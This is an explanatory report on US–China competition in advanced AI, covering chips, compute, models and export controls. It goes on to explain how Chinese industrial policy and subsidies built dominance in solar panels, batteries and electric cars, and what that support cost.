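# US–China competition in advanced AI: industrial policy, supply chains and the spread of capability

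## What are the United States and China competing for in AI?

The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the software agents that now write much of the world's computer code. Both governments expect AI to add to economic growth and military strength, and both promote it with industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, cheap credit, procurement, protection or mandates. To keep the most advanced chips away from Chinese firms, the American government also uses export controls, which require a licence before a product, technology or service goes to certain countries or users.

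The American and Chinese AI industries are organized differently. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes an American industry led by a few very large companies, with the federal government buying from them and removing obstacles. In China the state directs investment in infrastructure and research, and spreads its support across many firms. Market values give a rough idea of the difference. In June 2026 fifteen American technology companies with major stakes in AI accounted for about 38% of the country's equity value, against roughly 23% for a comparable Chinese group that excludes Huawei. The paper warns that judging one country by the other's measures of success leads to odd conclusions, and much of the argument over who is winning makes this mistake.

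### The layers of the AI industry

An AI model depends on a long chain of suppliers. Nvidia, the American company whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, divides the industry into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The chip layer needs to be divided further, because chipmaking tools, factories and memory come from different countries.

The bottom layer is minerals and electricity. Chip factories use rare earths, a group of metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Data centres run on electricity, and China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, Kyle Chan (2026) told a US House of Representatives committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The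 capacity China added over four years matched that of the entire American grid, while American developers wait in long queues to connect new power plants.

The two countries also compete over the tools that print, etch and coat circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print very fine patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and US pressure has kept them out of China. EUV is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off.

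Chip factories, or foundries, use those tools to make chips that other companies design. One Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's best foundry, SMIC, uses older lithography machines. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are major suppliers. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind, and even Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained Korean memory and silicon made by TSMC.

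AI chips are processors designed for training and running models. Nvidia dominates this layer, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. Nvidia's chips are also more powerful on average. To compare them, Epoch AI converts each chip into "H100-equivalents", multiples of the rated computing power of an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. On that scale, Nvidia's output comes to 23 million and Huawei's to 880,000, less than 4% as much. The measure doesn't account for software, where Nvidia is also ahead, or for Huawei's skill at wiring many weak chips into one large system, so it is only a rough guide to what the hardware can do in practice.

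Data centres house thousands of these chips. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though the count doesn't distinguish small sites from enormous ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Spending explains part of the gap. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

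Developers use data centres to train models, the programs that produce text, code, images or instructions for a robot. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the best frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are some months behind. Most leading American models are closed, so customers send requests over the internet and never hold the model. Many Chinese firms release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and adapt, though much else about them stays hidden, often including the training data. Jernite and colleagues count 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States that have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese developers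 have also been accused of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan considers the practice serious but thinks it cannot account for all of their progress, because their published research contains real innovations.

The top layer is applications, the products that use models. American firms earn more from software. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China is stronger in applying AI to machinery, because it has both the largest supply chain for robot parts and the largest manufacturing industry to use the robots in. However, Chan still ranks the American firms Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving technology.

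### Three things that people call a lead

In mid-2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described China as trailing "substantially" in AI. In September Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology*, 2026). Both descriptions can be fair, because a country can have the best model, the most computing power or the widest productive use of AI without having all three.

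The developer with the best model usually keeps its lead only briefly. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena, which ranks language models by relative performance, and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000; by March 2026 the gap had shrunk sharply, Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford's data. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached third place worldwide on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models.

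Compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models, gives a much steadier picture. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Using the same data, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) noted in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18%, which implies that its average AI chip has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. These figures are based on where chips are located, so they don't capture the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. Smuggling adds more uncertainty, but neither factor is likely to reverse an American lead of about seven to one.

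Productive use is the hardest of the three to measure, and the available indicators favor different countries. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and China installs more industrial robots than any other country, but American AI developers earn more revenue. A download may lead to no useful work, and revenue excludes the value that people get from free models. It can also be unclear whose success a given use represents. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer service agent. The American company gets cheaper customer service, and the Chinese developer gets influence over what the world's programmers build on, but little or no money.

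The three are loosely connected. Compute helps developers train better models, yet Chinese firms have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the American supply. A better model attracts users, but R. David Edelman of MIT and Brookings said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that some American companies run Chinese models because they cost about 5% as much. Wide use also requires compute. Running agents for hours at a time for millions of customers takes many chips, so a chip shortage can hold back adoption as well as training.

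### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Writers on this subject often say that diffusion will decide the outcome, but they mean two different things by it. Edelman uses the word to mean adoption, the spread of a technology's use across an economy, when he says that diffusion is where the power lies. People who worry about smuggled chips, stolen secrets or distillation use it to mean capability transfer, the movement of know-how or model ability from a leader to a rival. The Biden administration added to the confusion in January 2025 by issuing a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, since rescinded, which was mainly intended to cap exports of computing power to most of the world.

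A government will generally want more adoption at home and less transfer to its rival, but the same act can increase both. When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, programmers in Africa and Japan can build on it, and so can its American competitors. When an American company sells access to its best model, it gains customers, but some of them may record the model's answers to train their own. Closing off access would slow the transfer but also give up some of the adoption.

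### From the 2017 plan to December 2026

In 2017 China's government published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Chinese start-ups took 48% of the world's equity funding for AI that year, up from 11% in 2016, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the next month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. The controls hurt less at first than Beijing feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that met the rules. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American rivals at lower cost, and its release caused stock markets to fall sharply. As of December 2026,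 American companies still have the strongest models and most of the compute, but Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Washington has just tightened its chip rules again, and Congress has called in Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid concern over smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls.

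### Is it a race?

American officials tend to describe the competition in AI as a race. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," said Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, in a clip that opened the Brookings discussion in June 2026. Both guests, Chan and Edelman, disliked the word. Chan said that it "flattens everything", mainly because the two sides want different things. American laboratories pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do practically any mental task a person can. Chinese policymakers mostly want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and few of them treat AGI as the goal. Edelman agreed that the word oversimplifies, and added that in the United States it is often used to justify policies after the fact. He thought that the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese politics. That is somewhat at odds with Chan's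 account, but both could be true if Chinese leaders feel urgency about dependence on foreign technology, whatever they think of AGI.

Other critics object to the motives behind the word "race" or to its effects. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the military contractors Palantir and Scale AI pointed to China to urge a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and each later won lucrative defence contracts. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the story of competition has made cooperation with China unthinkable to many people in American industry and government. These are good reasons to be wary of the people who use the word, but a company can profit from a true warning, so they do not settle whether the word is accurate.

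The argument that the United States and China are in a literal race depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the main target of export controls has always been advanced AI rather than semiconductors. Training advanced AI takes a growing number of chips, from about 25,000 for GPT-4 to perhaps millions for a model in 2030. If the first country to build such systems gains an advantage that the second cannot overcome, a lead of a few months matters enormously and computing power is the resource to compete for. Edelman doubts that AGI will arrive at a single identifiable moment. He said that nobody will get a memo announcing it and that a form of it arguably already exists. The disagreement is therefore a factual one, about whether a small initial lead in the technology lets a country stay far ahead.

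Chan himself still uses the word "race". In *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI*, written after the release of Kimi K3, he described a "bigger AI race" between the two countries, a contest over global power. He had told Congress in April that China is running several races at once, in model efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, so he probably thinks the mistake is to imagine only one.

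Edelman compares China's cheap, nearly-as-good open models to its strategy in 5G mobile networks, where the United States came to rely on hardware made elsewhere. Huang, who has an interest in this argument because he has chips to sell in China, warned in Business Today's *Jensen Huang Breaks Down AI* (2025) that China could soon export complete AI systems, from chips to applications. Chan is more doubtful that China will catch up in chips, because the leaders are moving very fast, while the leaders it caught in other industries were moving slowly. China also once trailed in solar panels and electric cars and now dominates both, but it is unclear whether AI will go the same way.

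## How did China come to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars?

Chinese companies did not invent the solar panel, the lithium-ion battery or the electric car. In 2004 Japan accounted for 43% of the world's solar patent applications and China for 13%, according to CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. By 2024 China's share was about 65%. Patent counts are a poor guide to quality, but production figures show the same reversal. In all three industries subsidies created a market, Chinese firms acquired foreign technology, and their costs fell as they grew. The industries differed mainly in who paid, with German electricity customers financing much of the early growth in solar and the Chinese state building its own market for electric cars.

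### Solar panels

Researchers at Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades solar power cost too much for most uses on the ground. Germany changed that with a feed-in tariff, which gave renewable electricity producers long-term contracts at prices above the retail rate. The government raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004, and installations then rose sharply, according to the think tank MacroPolo. World demand for solar cells grew by about 53% a year between 2000 and 2010.

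To make solar panels, producers purify silicon into polysilicon, slice it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate current, and assemble the cells into panels, or modules. Chinese firms entered near the end of this chain and later worked back towards the raw material. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, opened the first cell line of his company Suntech in 2002, with a capacity of 10 megawatts a year. Ted Szpitalak, a former acquisitions manager at an Australian solar company, bought mostly second-hand equipment for the line and got it running. SolarWorld, a European competitor, opened its first line a week later and reported spending €40 million on a ready-made 30-megawatt plant, according to the industry history *Revisiting the history books*.

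City governments found resources for solar firms like Suntech, and Western investors supplied much of the capital. The Chinese industry spent about $30 billion on manufacturing equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. Cheap labour helped at first, but automation later made it less important. By 2011 China made about 62% of the world's solar cells and modules.

The boom depended on debt and foreign customers. According to CSIS, the large Chinese manufacturers exported 90% of their output in 2009 and 2010. Beijing had also made renewable energy one of seven strategic industries eligible for loans and tax breaks, and at one point the industry was making roughly two panels for every one ordered from abroad, according to Scientific American's *Why China Is Dominating the Solar Industry*. Then the eurozone crisis of 2011 led European governments to cut their subsidies, and in 2012 the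 United States imposed anti-dumping duties. Hundreds of Chinese firms stopped production, and two of the largest, Suntech and LDK, collapsed in 2013. The central government did more to rescue the industry after foreign demand failed than it had done to start it. It had introduced a feed-in tariff in 2011, and it now set ambitious installation targets to create demand at home.

China made about 83% of the world's solar modules in 2025 (574.5 of 693.6 gigawatts), according to the Chinese industry association's count in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2026) puts the share at 80%. China's share of the earlier stages, such as making wafers and cells, is even higher, because assembly is the easiest step to move abroad. American factories could assemble more than 50 gigawatts of modules a year by early 2025, up from 14.5 in 2023, but they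 still imported most of their wafers and cells.

### Learning by doing

Solar prices fell so far partly because of learning by doing, in which a product's unit cost falls as producers gain experience making it. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright found a regular pattern in the cost of aeroplanes, now known as Wright's law. Each time cumulative output doubles, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate. If the first unit costs C, the cost after x units is C × x^(−b), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b = 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. After ten doublings, cumulative output is 1,024 times higher and unit cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level.

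For solar, a 20% learning rate is cautious. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* uses it because it is the average of many earlier studies. The page also gives prices of $106 a watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, with nearly 21 doublings of installed capacity in between. Those figures imply a rate of about 24%, but the page's own calculation contains an arithmetical error and gives 19.3%. The latest industry estimate, reported in PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), is 26% for 1976 to 2025. At that rate, ten doublings would leave only 5% of the original price. However, these rates are based on prices, while Wright's law is about costs. Modules sold for about $0.09 a watt at the end of 2025, when many manufacturers were losing money, so part of the recent fall in prices did not come from lower costs.

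Falling costs alongside rising production don't by themselves prove that experience lowers costs, since lower costs also lead people to buy more. Our World in Data cites a study of American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war rather than on prices. Prices fell faster as production experience grew, then returned to a slower decline when the war ended. Even so, a raw learning rate includes much besides the effect of experience. For lithium-ion batteries, the research firm BloombergNEF estimates a rate of about 18% per doubling of cumulative production, according to Full Stack Economics' *Why battery costs have plunged 89 percent since 2010*. *Drive Down the Cost*, by Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, finds a rate of 9.2% after separating out general technical progress, economies of scale, input costs and experience in assembling the cars. Ten doublings at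 9.2% leave 38% of the original cost, compared with 14% at 18%. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and data, but it suggests that factory size and cheaper inputs matter about as much as experience in making batteries.

Japanese and German firms lost their lead in solar panels, even though Wright's law would seem to favour whoever started first. One reason is the speed of growth. At 53% a year, an industry makes as many panels every 20 months or so as it had made in its entire history, so an early lead in experience soon becomes a small part of the total. The other reason is that new Chinese firms could buy much of the experience, because equipment makers built what they had learned from earlier customers into the machines they sold.

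### Batteries and electric cars

China created demand for electric cars with purchase subsidies worth up to 40% of a car's price, according to the trade publication Argus Media. Some cities that rationed number plates to limit traffic also favoured electric cars when issuing them. Shanghai auctioned plates for petrol cars but gave them free to buyers of electric ones, and Beijing, which allocated plates by lottery, gave electric cars a separate quota.

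The government then directed this demand towards Chinese batteries. From 2015 the industry ministry published a list of approved battery suppliers, which grew to 57 companies, all domestic. Joining was formally voluntary. The state broadcaster CGTN (2019) wrote that cars needed a listed battery to qualify for the subsidy, while Quartz wrote only that a listed battery made a subsidy more likely. A carmaker that chose an unlisted battery therefore risked a price disadvantage that few could survive. In June 2016 the ministry left the South Korean firms LG Chem and Samsung SDI off the list, even though they made batteries in China, according to Caixin's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Hit By Battery Troubles* (2016). Samsung SDI suspended the expansion of its Xi'an plant in early 2017, and LG Chem sold its Nanjing battery factory, the car site News18a reported.

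Chinese suppliers, above all CATL and BYD, got the orders. These orders gave them more experience, and their costs fell faster than those of Panasonic and Samsung, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of research by Barwick and colleagues. The timing mattered because the rule sheltered these firms while they were still catching up. The ministry abolished the list in June 2019. Foreign battery makers welcomed the decision, but one official said they could not be certain the subsidies themselves would end (Sun, Yang and Goh, 2019, *China scraps list of recommended auto battery suppliers*).

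Around the same time, China let in a strong foreign competitor, Tesla, which began production in Shanghai at the end of 2019 in the country's first wholly foreign-owned car factory. Lee's *China Includes Two Electric Vehicle Models Equipped with Korean Company Batteries* reports that by March 2020 the government had admitted the Shanghai-built Model 3 to its subsidy scheme, even though the car used batteries from LG Chem, a Korean company. Tesla soon bought from CATL as well. According to a common account, Chinese parts makers learned to meet Tesla's demanding standards and then applied them in their work for domestic carmakers. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of the later growth Tesla caused, since CATL and BYD were already large.

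Chinese carmakers have overtaken foreign companies as the main exporters of electric cars made in China. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in its *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) that Chinese carmakers built fewer than two in five of these exported cars in 2021, while Tesla and other foreign companies built the rest. By 2025 the Chinese carmakers' share had risen to four in five, though the number of cars exported by foreign companies had stayed roughly level.

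China built about 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars made worldwide in 2025. That year, electric models made up more than half of car sales in China for the first time, according to the IEA. The table shows China's share of world output at each stage of the solar and electric-car supply chains.

| Product | China's share of world output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 93% (2024) | CSIS |
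| Solar wafers | 97% (2024) | CSIS |
| Solar cells | 92% (2024) | CSIS |
| Solar modules | 83% (2025) | TaiyangNews |
| Battery anode material | over 90% (2025) | IEA |
| Battery cathode material | about 85% (2025) | IEA |
| Battery cells | over 80% (2025) | IEA |
| Electric cars | 70–75% (2025) | IEA |

### Provincial rivalry and "involution"

China's national plans leave much of the work to provinces and cities. Local officials want growth, jobs and tax revenue, so when Beijing names a priority, many try to build the same industry at once. After China pledged in 2020 to cut its carbon emissions, local governments offered solar manufacturers land, tax breaks and finance. CSIS describes much of the resulting investment as repetitive and low-quality.

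Polysilicon is an example of the overcapacity that followed. A shortage pushed the price to $39 a kilogram in 2022, and Chinese producers expanded until they could make about 3.25 million tonnes a year by the end of 2024. In 2025 they made only 1.3 million tonnes, according to IEA PVPS's *China 2025 Country Update*, and by March 2026 the price was below $6. A price war normally ends when the weakest firms close. Tongwei, the market leader, tried to force them out but failed because most of the new entrants had wealthy parent companies, as Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* explains. Local governments also have reason to keep a factory open, since they would lose its jobs and tax revenue while most of the benefit of closing it would go to producers elsewhere.

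The rest of the solar industry has the same overcapacity, meaning that its factories can make far more than can be sold at a profit. The world's module factories could have made 1,430 gigawatts in 2025, about twice what they produced. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*. Kaizuka and Okazaki collected 2025 forecasts for just five Chinese companies (Tongwei, Trina, LONGi, Jinko and JA Solar), which add up to losses of between $4.6 billion and $5.2 billion. Battery makers have done better, though a few companies earn much of the profit.

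Companies that can't make money at home look for customers abroad. China's electric-car exports doubled in 2025 to more than 2.5 million during a domestic price war. In the first quarter of 2026 they more than doubled from a year earlier, while domestic sales of electric and plug-in cars fell by almost a quarter. Some of the exported cars may be unsold, because shipments in 2025 exceeded overseas sales by more than 25%. In solar, installations in China fell by 66% in the first half of 2026 while exports rose by 24% to $17.2 billion, TaiyangNews reported.

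Chinese officials call this self-defeating competition "involution". CSIS notes that this lets them avoid the word "overcapacity", which is more politically charged because foreign governments use it to justify tariffs. Their campaign against it aims to stop companies from selling below cost and local governments from subsidising duplicate factories. In December 2025 nine polysilicon producers and the industry association set up a joint company with 3 billion yuan of capital, following a plan to buy and retire about a third of the industry's inefficient capacity. The next month the market regulator warned that the venture might break antitrust law, and prices began to fall again. Beijing has had more success with measures it controls directly. On 1 April 2026 it ended the value-added tax refund on solar exports, which had made Chinese panels cheaper for foreign buyers.

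In one sign of recovery, polysilicon makers' margins improved in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon News*. But the government does not seem to want a much smaller industry. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) finds that Beijing is removing redundant local subsidies while pushing crowded industries to upgrade and win market share, rather than cutting their capacity. Price wars cost Chinese shareholders and lenders money, but they can also drive foreign competitors out of business. The Swiss solar firm Meyer Burger closed its main German factory in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025. CSIS expects the shakeout to leave the surviving Chinese firms stronger.

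### What let a follower overtake

One condition was a stable product design, which gave later entrants a fixed target. About 98% of solar module manufacturing capacity still uses crystalline silicon, the material of the early cells. Cell designs have changed quickly, with one improved type going from 8% to 70% of the market in three years, but manufacturers could build on what they already knew. Electric cars fit this pattern less well, because the move from engines to batteries was a sharp break from earlier designs. It helped Chinese carmakers because their foreign rivals' expertise in engines lost much of its value. Lithium-ion batteries then gave the industry a stable technology to improve.

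Newcomers also needed to be able to buy the production equipment, as Suntech did, and to cut costs by producing at scale. A newcomer that can't buy the equipment has to reinvent the process before it can start learning from production. If costs don't fall with scale, a large subsidised market still produces a large industry, but doesn't necessarily make its products cheaper.

Trade mattered most for solar. Panels are easy to ship, so a German subsidy could pay for a factory in China. A large home market can partly substitute for foreign demand. China, for example, makes more than 90% of the world's electric trucks and exports less than 0.5% of them. Chinese battery and electric car makers also relied on the home market before they exported in large volumes.

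Finally, solar firms needed financing to survive periods of losses. City governments, state banks and wealthy parent companies provided it during a collapse in 2012 and 2013 and are providing it again in the current slump. This support kept skills and factories in place until demand returned, but it also kept open firms that should have closed.

Industries where China has struggled are a useful check on this list, which is drawn from only three successes. In its preface to the report by Boullenois and colleagues, the US Chamber of Commerce names advanced semiconductors, aerospace and biomedicine as fields where Chinese firms still trail despite a decade of state support. Chipmaking offers large gains from scale and has plenty of long-term Chinese funding, but China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. All three fields are also technically harder than making solar panels, which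 may explain some of the difference.

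## Did state support cause China's industrial gains, and what did it cost?

China has spent heavily on solar panels, batteries and electric cars, but also on advanced chips and aircraft, where its firms still trail. It is hard to estimate how each industry would have done without the money, partly because the government often backs industries that are already growing. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, points out that Beijing tends to increase support for sectors that already have momentum. When such a sector later succeeds, policy may only have reinforced a trend. Successes are also easier to remember than failures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Chinese Industrial Policy Anchor Not Engine* that failures greatly outnumber successes in aircraft and semiconductors.

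In *China's Trade Dominance and the Role of Industrial Policies*, de Soyres, Fisgin and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve counted Chinese policy interventions in roughly 200 sectors from 2017 to 2024. Exports grew faster in sectors with more interventions, by about 9 percentage points for each additional 100, and the 15 most-supported sectors accounted for 76% of the rise in China's trade surplus. But the number of interventions explains only a tenth of the variation in export growth, and the count gives a small grant the same weight as a large loan programme. Simple comparisons between industries can't establish whether state support caused the gains, and the economists do not claim to have done so.

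Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) note in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* that systematic study of Chinese industrial policy is still at an early stage. A few economists have gone beyond correlation by estimating how an industry would have fared without state support.

### What the subsidies built

Shipbuilding is the best-documented case of waste. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) uses data on individual firms from 1998 to 2014 to examine China's campaign to make its shipbuilding industry the world's largest. Much of the support was hidden, so the economists inferred it from how shipyards behaved, a method they explain in *Industrial Policy* (2024). They modelled each yard's decisions about whether to enter the industry, how much to invest, how many ships to build and when to leave. If Chinese yards entered, invested or built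 more than prices and ordinary costs would justify, the difference measures the subsidy. The economists can then run the model without the subsidy.

They found that the policy sharply raised China's investment and its share of the world market, but earned low returns. It split the industry among too many firms, left shipyards idle and pushed down the world price of ships. In an earlier version of the research, *China's Industrial Policy*, they concluded that a government seeking market share could justify subsidies for production and investment, but that subsidies for new firms to enter the industry were wasteful. Entry subsidies matter most to firms that would not have opened without them, and those firms are likely to be weak.

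Entry subsidies nevertheless received most of the money, according to the economists' column *Industrial policy* (2019). The government's "white list" of shipyards to support also left out the most efficient ones. The government could have avoided much of the damage by favouring productive yards and by spending more in slumps and less in booms, when yards would have expanded anyway.

Solar subsidies did much better. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) collected data on 358 Chinese cities and 1,718 solar firms. In local regulations, they found 78 city-level subsidies, the first from 2007. Most paid for installing panels, 27 paid for making them, and 12 of those 27 also rewarded innovation. Only 43 cities had introduced any solar subsidy by 2020, which left many others for comparison.

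A plain comparison would mislead if the cities that chose subsidies were already doing well. The researchers therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares each subsidising city with a weighted mix of cities that never paid solar subsidies. The weights are chosen so that the mix followed a similar trend before the subsidy began, and the gap that opens afterwards measures the subsidy's effect. On average, solar patenting rose by 64%, or about 8.4 patents per city per year. Revenue, production capacity, exports and the number of firms also rose sharply, and the gains lasted. Official announcements that encouraged solar power but offered no money had no measurable effect.

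A city can also gain by drawing firms from its neighbours, which doesn't benefit the country as a whole. To allow for this, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of the national industry in which cities take business from each other and learn from each other. In the model, the subsidies account for 45% of the growth in solar innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 of benefits, and about twice that after counting the value of lower carbon emissions.

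These are impressive returns, but the data end in 2020, so the estimate leaves out the price collapse and heavy losses of recent years. It also leaves out the losses of solar manufacturers in other countries. In the study's estimates, innovation subsidies are the best value, but no city offered them without production subsidies, so that result depends more on the model than on direct observation. Even on these figures, city subsidies account for less than half of the industry's revenue growth. Foreign demand must account for a large part of the rest.

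Demand may also explain some of the difference between ships and solar panels. The world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold between 2004 and 2019, so new factories could usually find buyers eventually. Orders for ships go through booms and busts, so a shipyard that opens during a boom may soon have nothing to build.

In batteries, learning by doing multiplied the effect of subsidies. A subsidy for electric cars raises sales, and the extra production makes batteries cheaper, which raises sales again. The battery study by Barwick and colleagues covers 13 countries with about 95% of the world's electric-car sales. In an earlier version of its results, summarised by the University of Chicago, subsidies alone would raise global sales by 29.9%, and subsidies and learning together would raise them by 170%.

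The study also gives a reason to subsidize battery makers. They keep only a small part of the benefit from their own learning, because most of it goes to carmakers and drivers, so without a subsidy they produce less than would be best for society. In *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found that 10% more financial support for makers of electric cars and batteries also led to about 4% more innovation in electric vehicles, as measured by patents.

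Who benefited depended on where the batteries came from. American and European subsidies partly benefited companies in Japan and South Korea, while China kept 93% of the welfare gains from its own, according to Stanford SCCEI. China imported few electric cars, and its rules steered carmakers to domestic batteries. Barwick and colleagues find that those rules hurt consumers and would have made China worse off overall if it had introduced them five years later.

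### Productivity and the bill

Subsidies look much less successful when measured by productivity instead of output. Since 2007, China has required listed companies to disclose their direct subsidies, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren used the disclosures from 2007 to 2018 and found that less productive firms tended to get more money, which appeared to slow their later productivity growth. Even subsidies for research or new equipment did not help productivity. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy but later declined, possibly because some firms had manipulated their staff numbers to qualify.

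Branstetter and colleagues describe their analysis as largely descriptive, and direct subsidies are only one of the government's tools. Their results are compatible with the success of solar subsidies, because a company can use a subsidy to build factories and win customers without becoming more productive. The listed firms include companies in declining industries, and officials may have cared more about jobs than efficiency. DiPippo and colleagues cite Bulman, Yan and Zhang (2022), who found that local officials protect their own careers by steering subsidies to large, loss-making firms.

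The same split between growth and efficiency appears across countries. According to a 2026 analysis by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, subsidies explain about 22% of the world market share that expanding firms gained, and 60% of the share that Chinese firms gained. But the subsidies did not bring significant gains in productivity or profit.

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the most comprehensive estimate of the cost. It uses company accounts and the land registry to value cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. Together these cost about 4% of GDP a year, which would be nearly $800 billion at China's 2025 GDP. Much of this is a transfer from taxpayers and savers to companies, so it is not all lost to the economy.

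Industrial policy causes an economic loss when it puts labour and capital in the wrong places. Subsidies lead some industries to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers lead others to produce too little. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that this misallocation lowers China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%. This is a reduction in the level of productivity, not a loss of 1.2% every year. DiPippo and colleagues put the corresponding loss of GDP at up to 2%. A government that also wants secure supplies and military strength may consider this loss acceptable.

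Local rivalry adds to the waste. Firms have lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that copy other cities' industrial policies, according to research by Fang, Li and Lu that Stanford SCCEI summarises in *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Copying may not be the only cause, since weak cities are probably more likely to copy. Cities do better when they back industries in which they already have some advantage, but that advantage also makes it harder to tell how much the policy contributed.

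Beijing has been changing how it supports industry. Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since peaking around 2022, as local budgets tightened, according to DiPippo and colleagues. The state now relies more on investment funds, targeted credit and mandates, such as requirements to adopt particular technologies. Mandates cost the government little. If the required product is worse or more expensive than a foreign one, the buyer bears the cost, which subsidy figures don't include. Lower subsidies are therefore poor evidence that total support has fallen. China's record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025 also doesn't show that its industries no longer need help, because they built many of their factories when subsidies were higher.

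### Made in China 2025 and the technologies it could not buy

In 2015 China launched Made in China 2025, a plan to build up ten advanced manufacturing sectors over the following decade. An official advisory body set more than 250 targets for market share, local sourcing and new technology. The plan soon alarmed foreign governments, and Beijing stopped using the name in 2018 but kept the policies.

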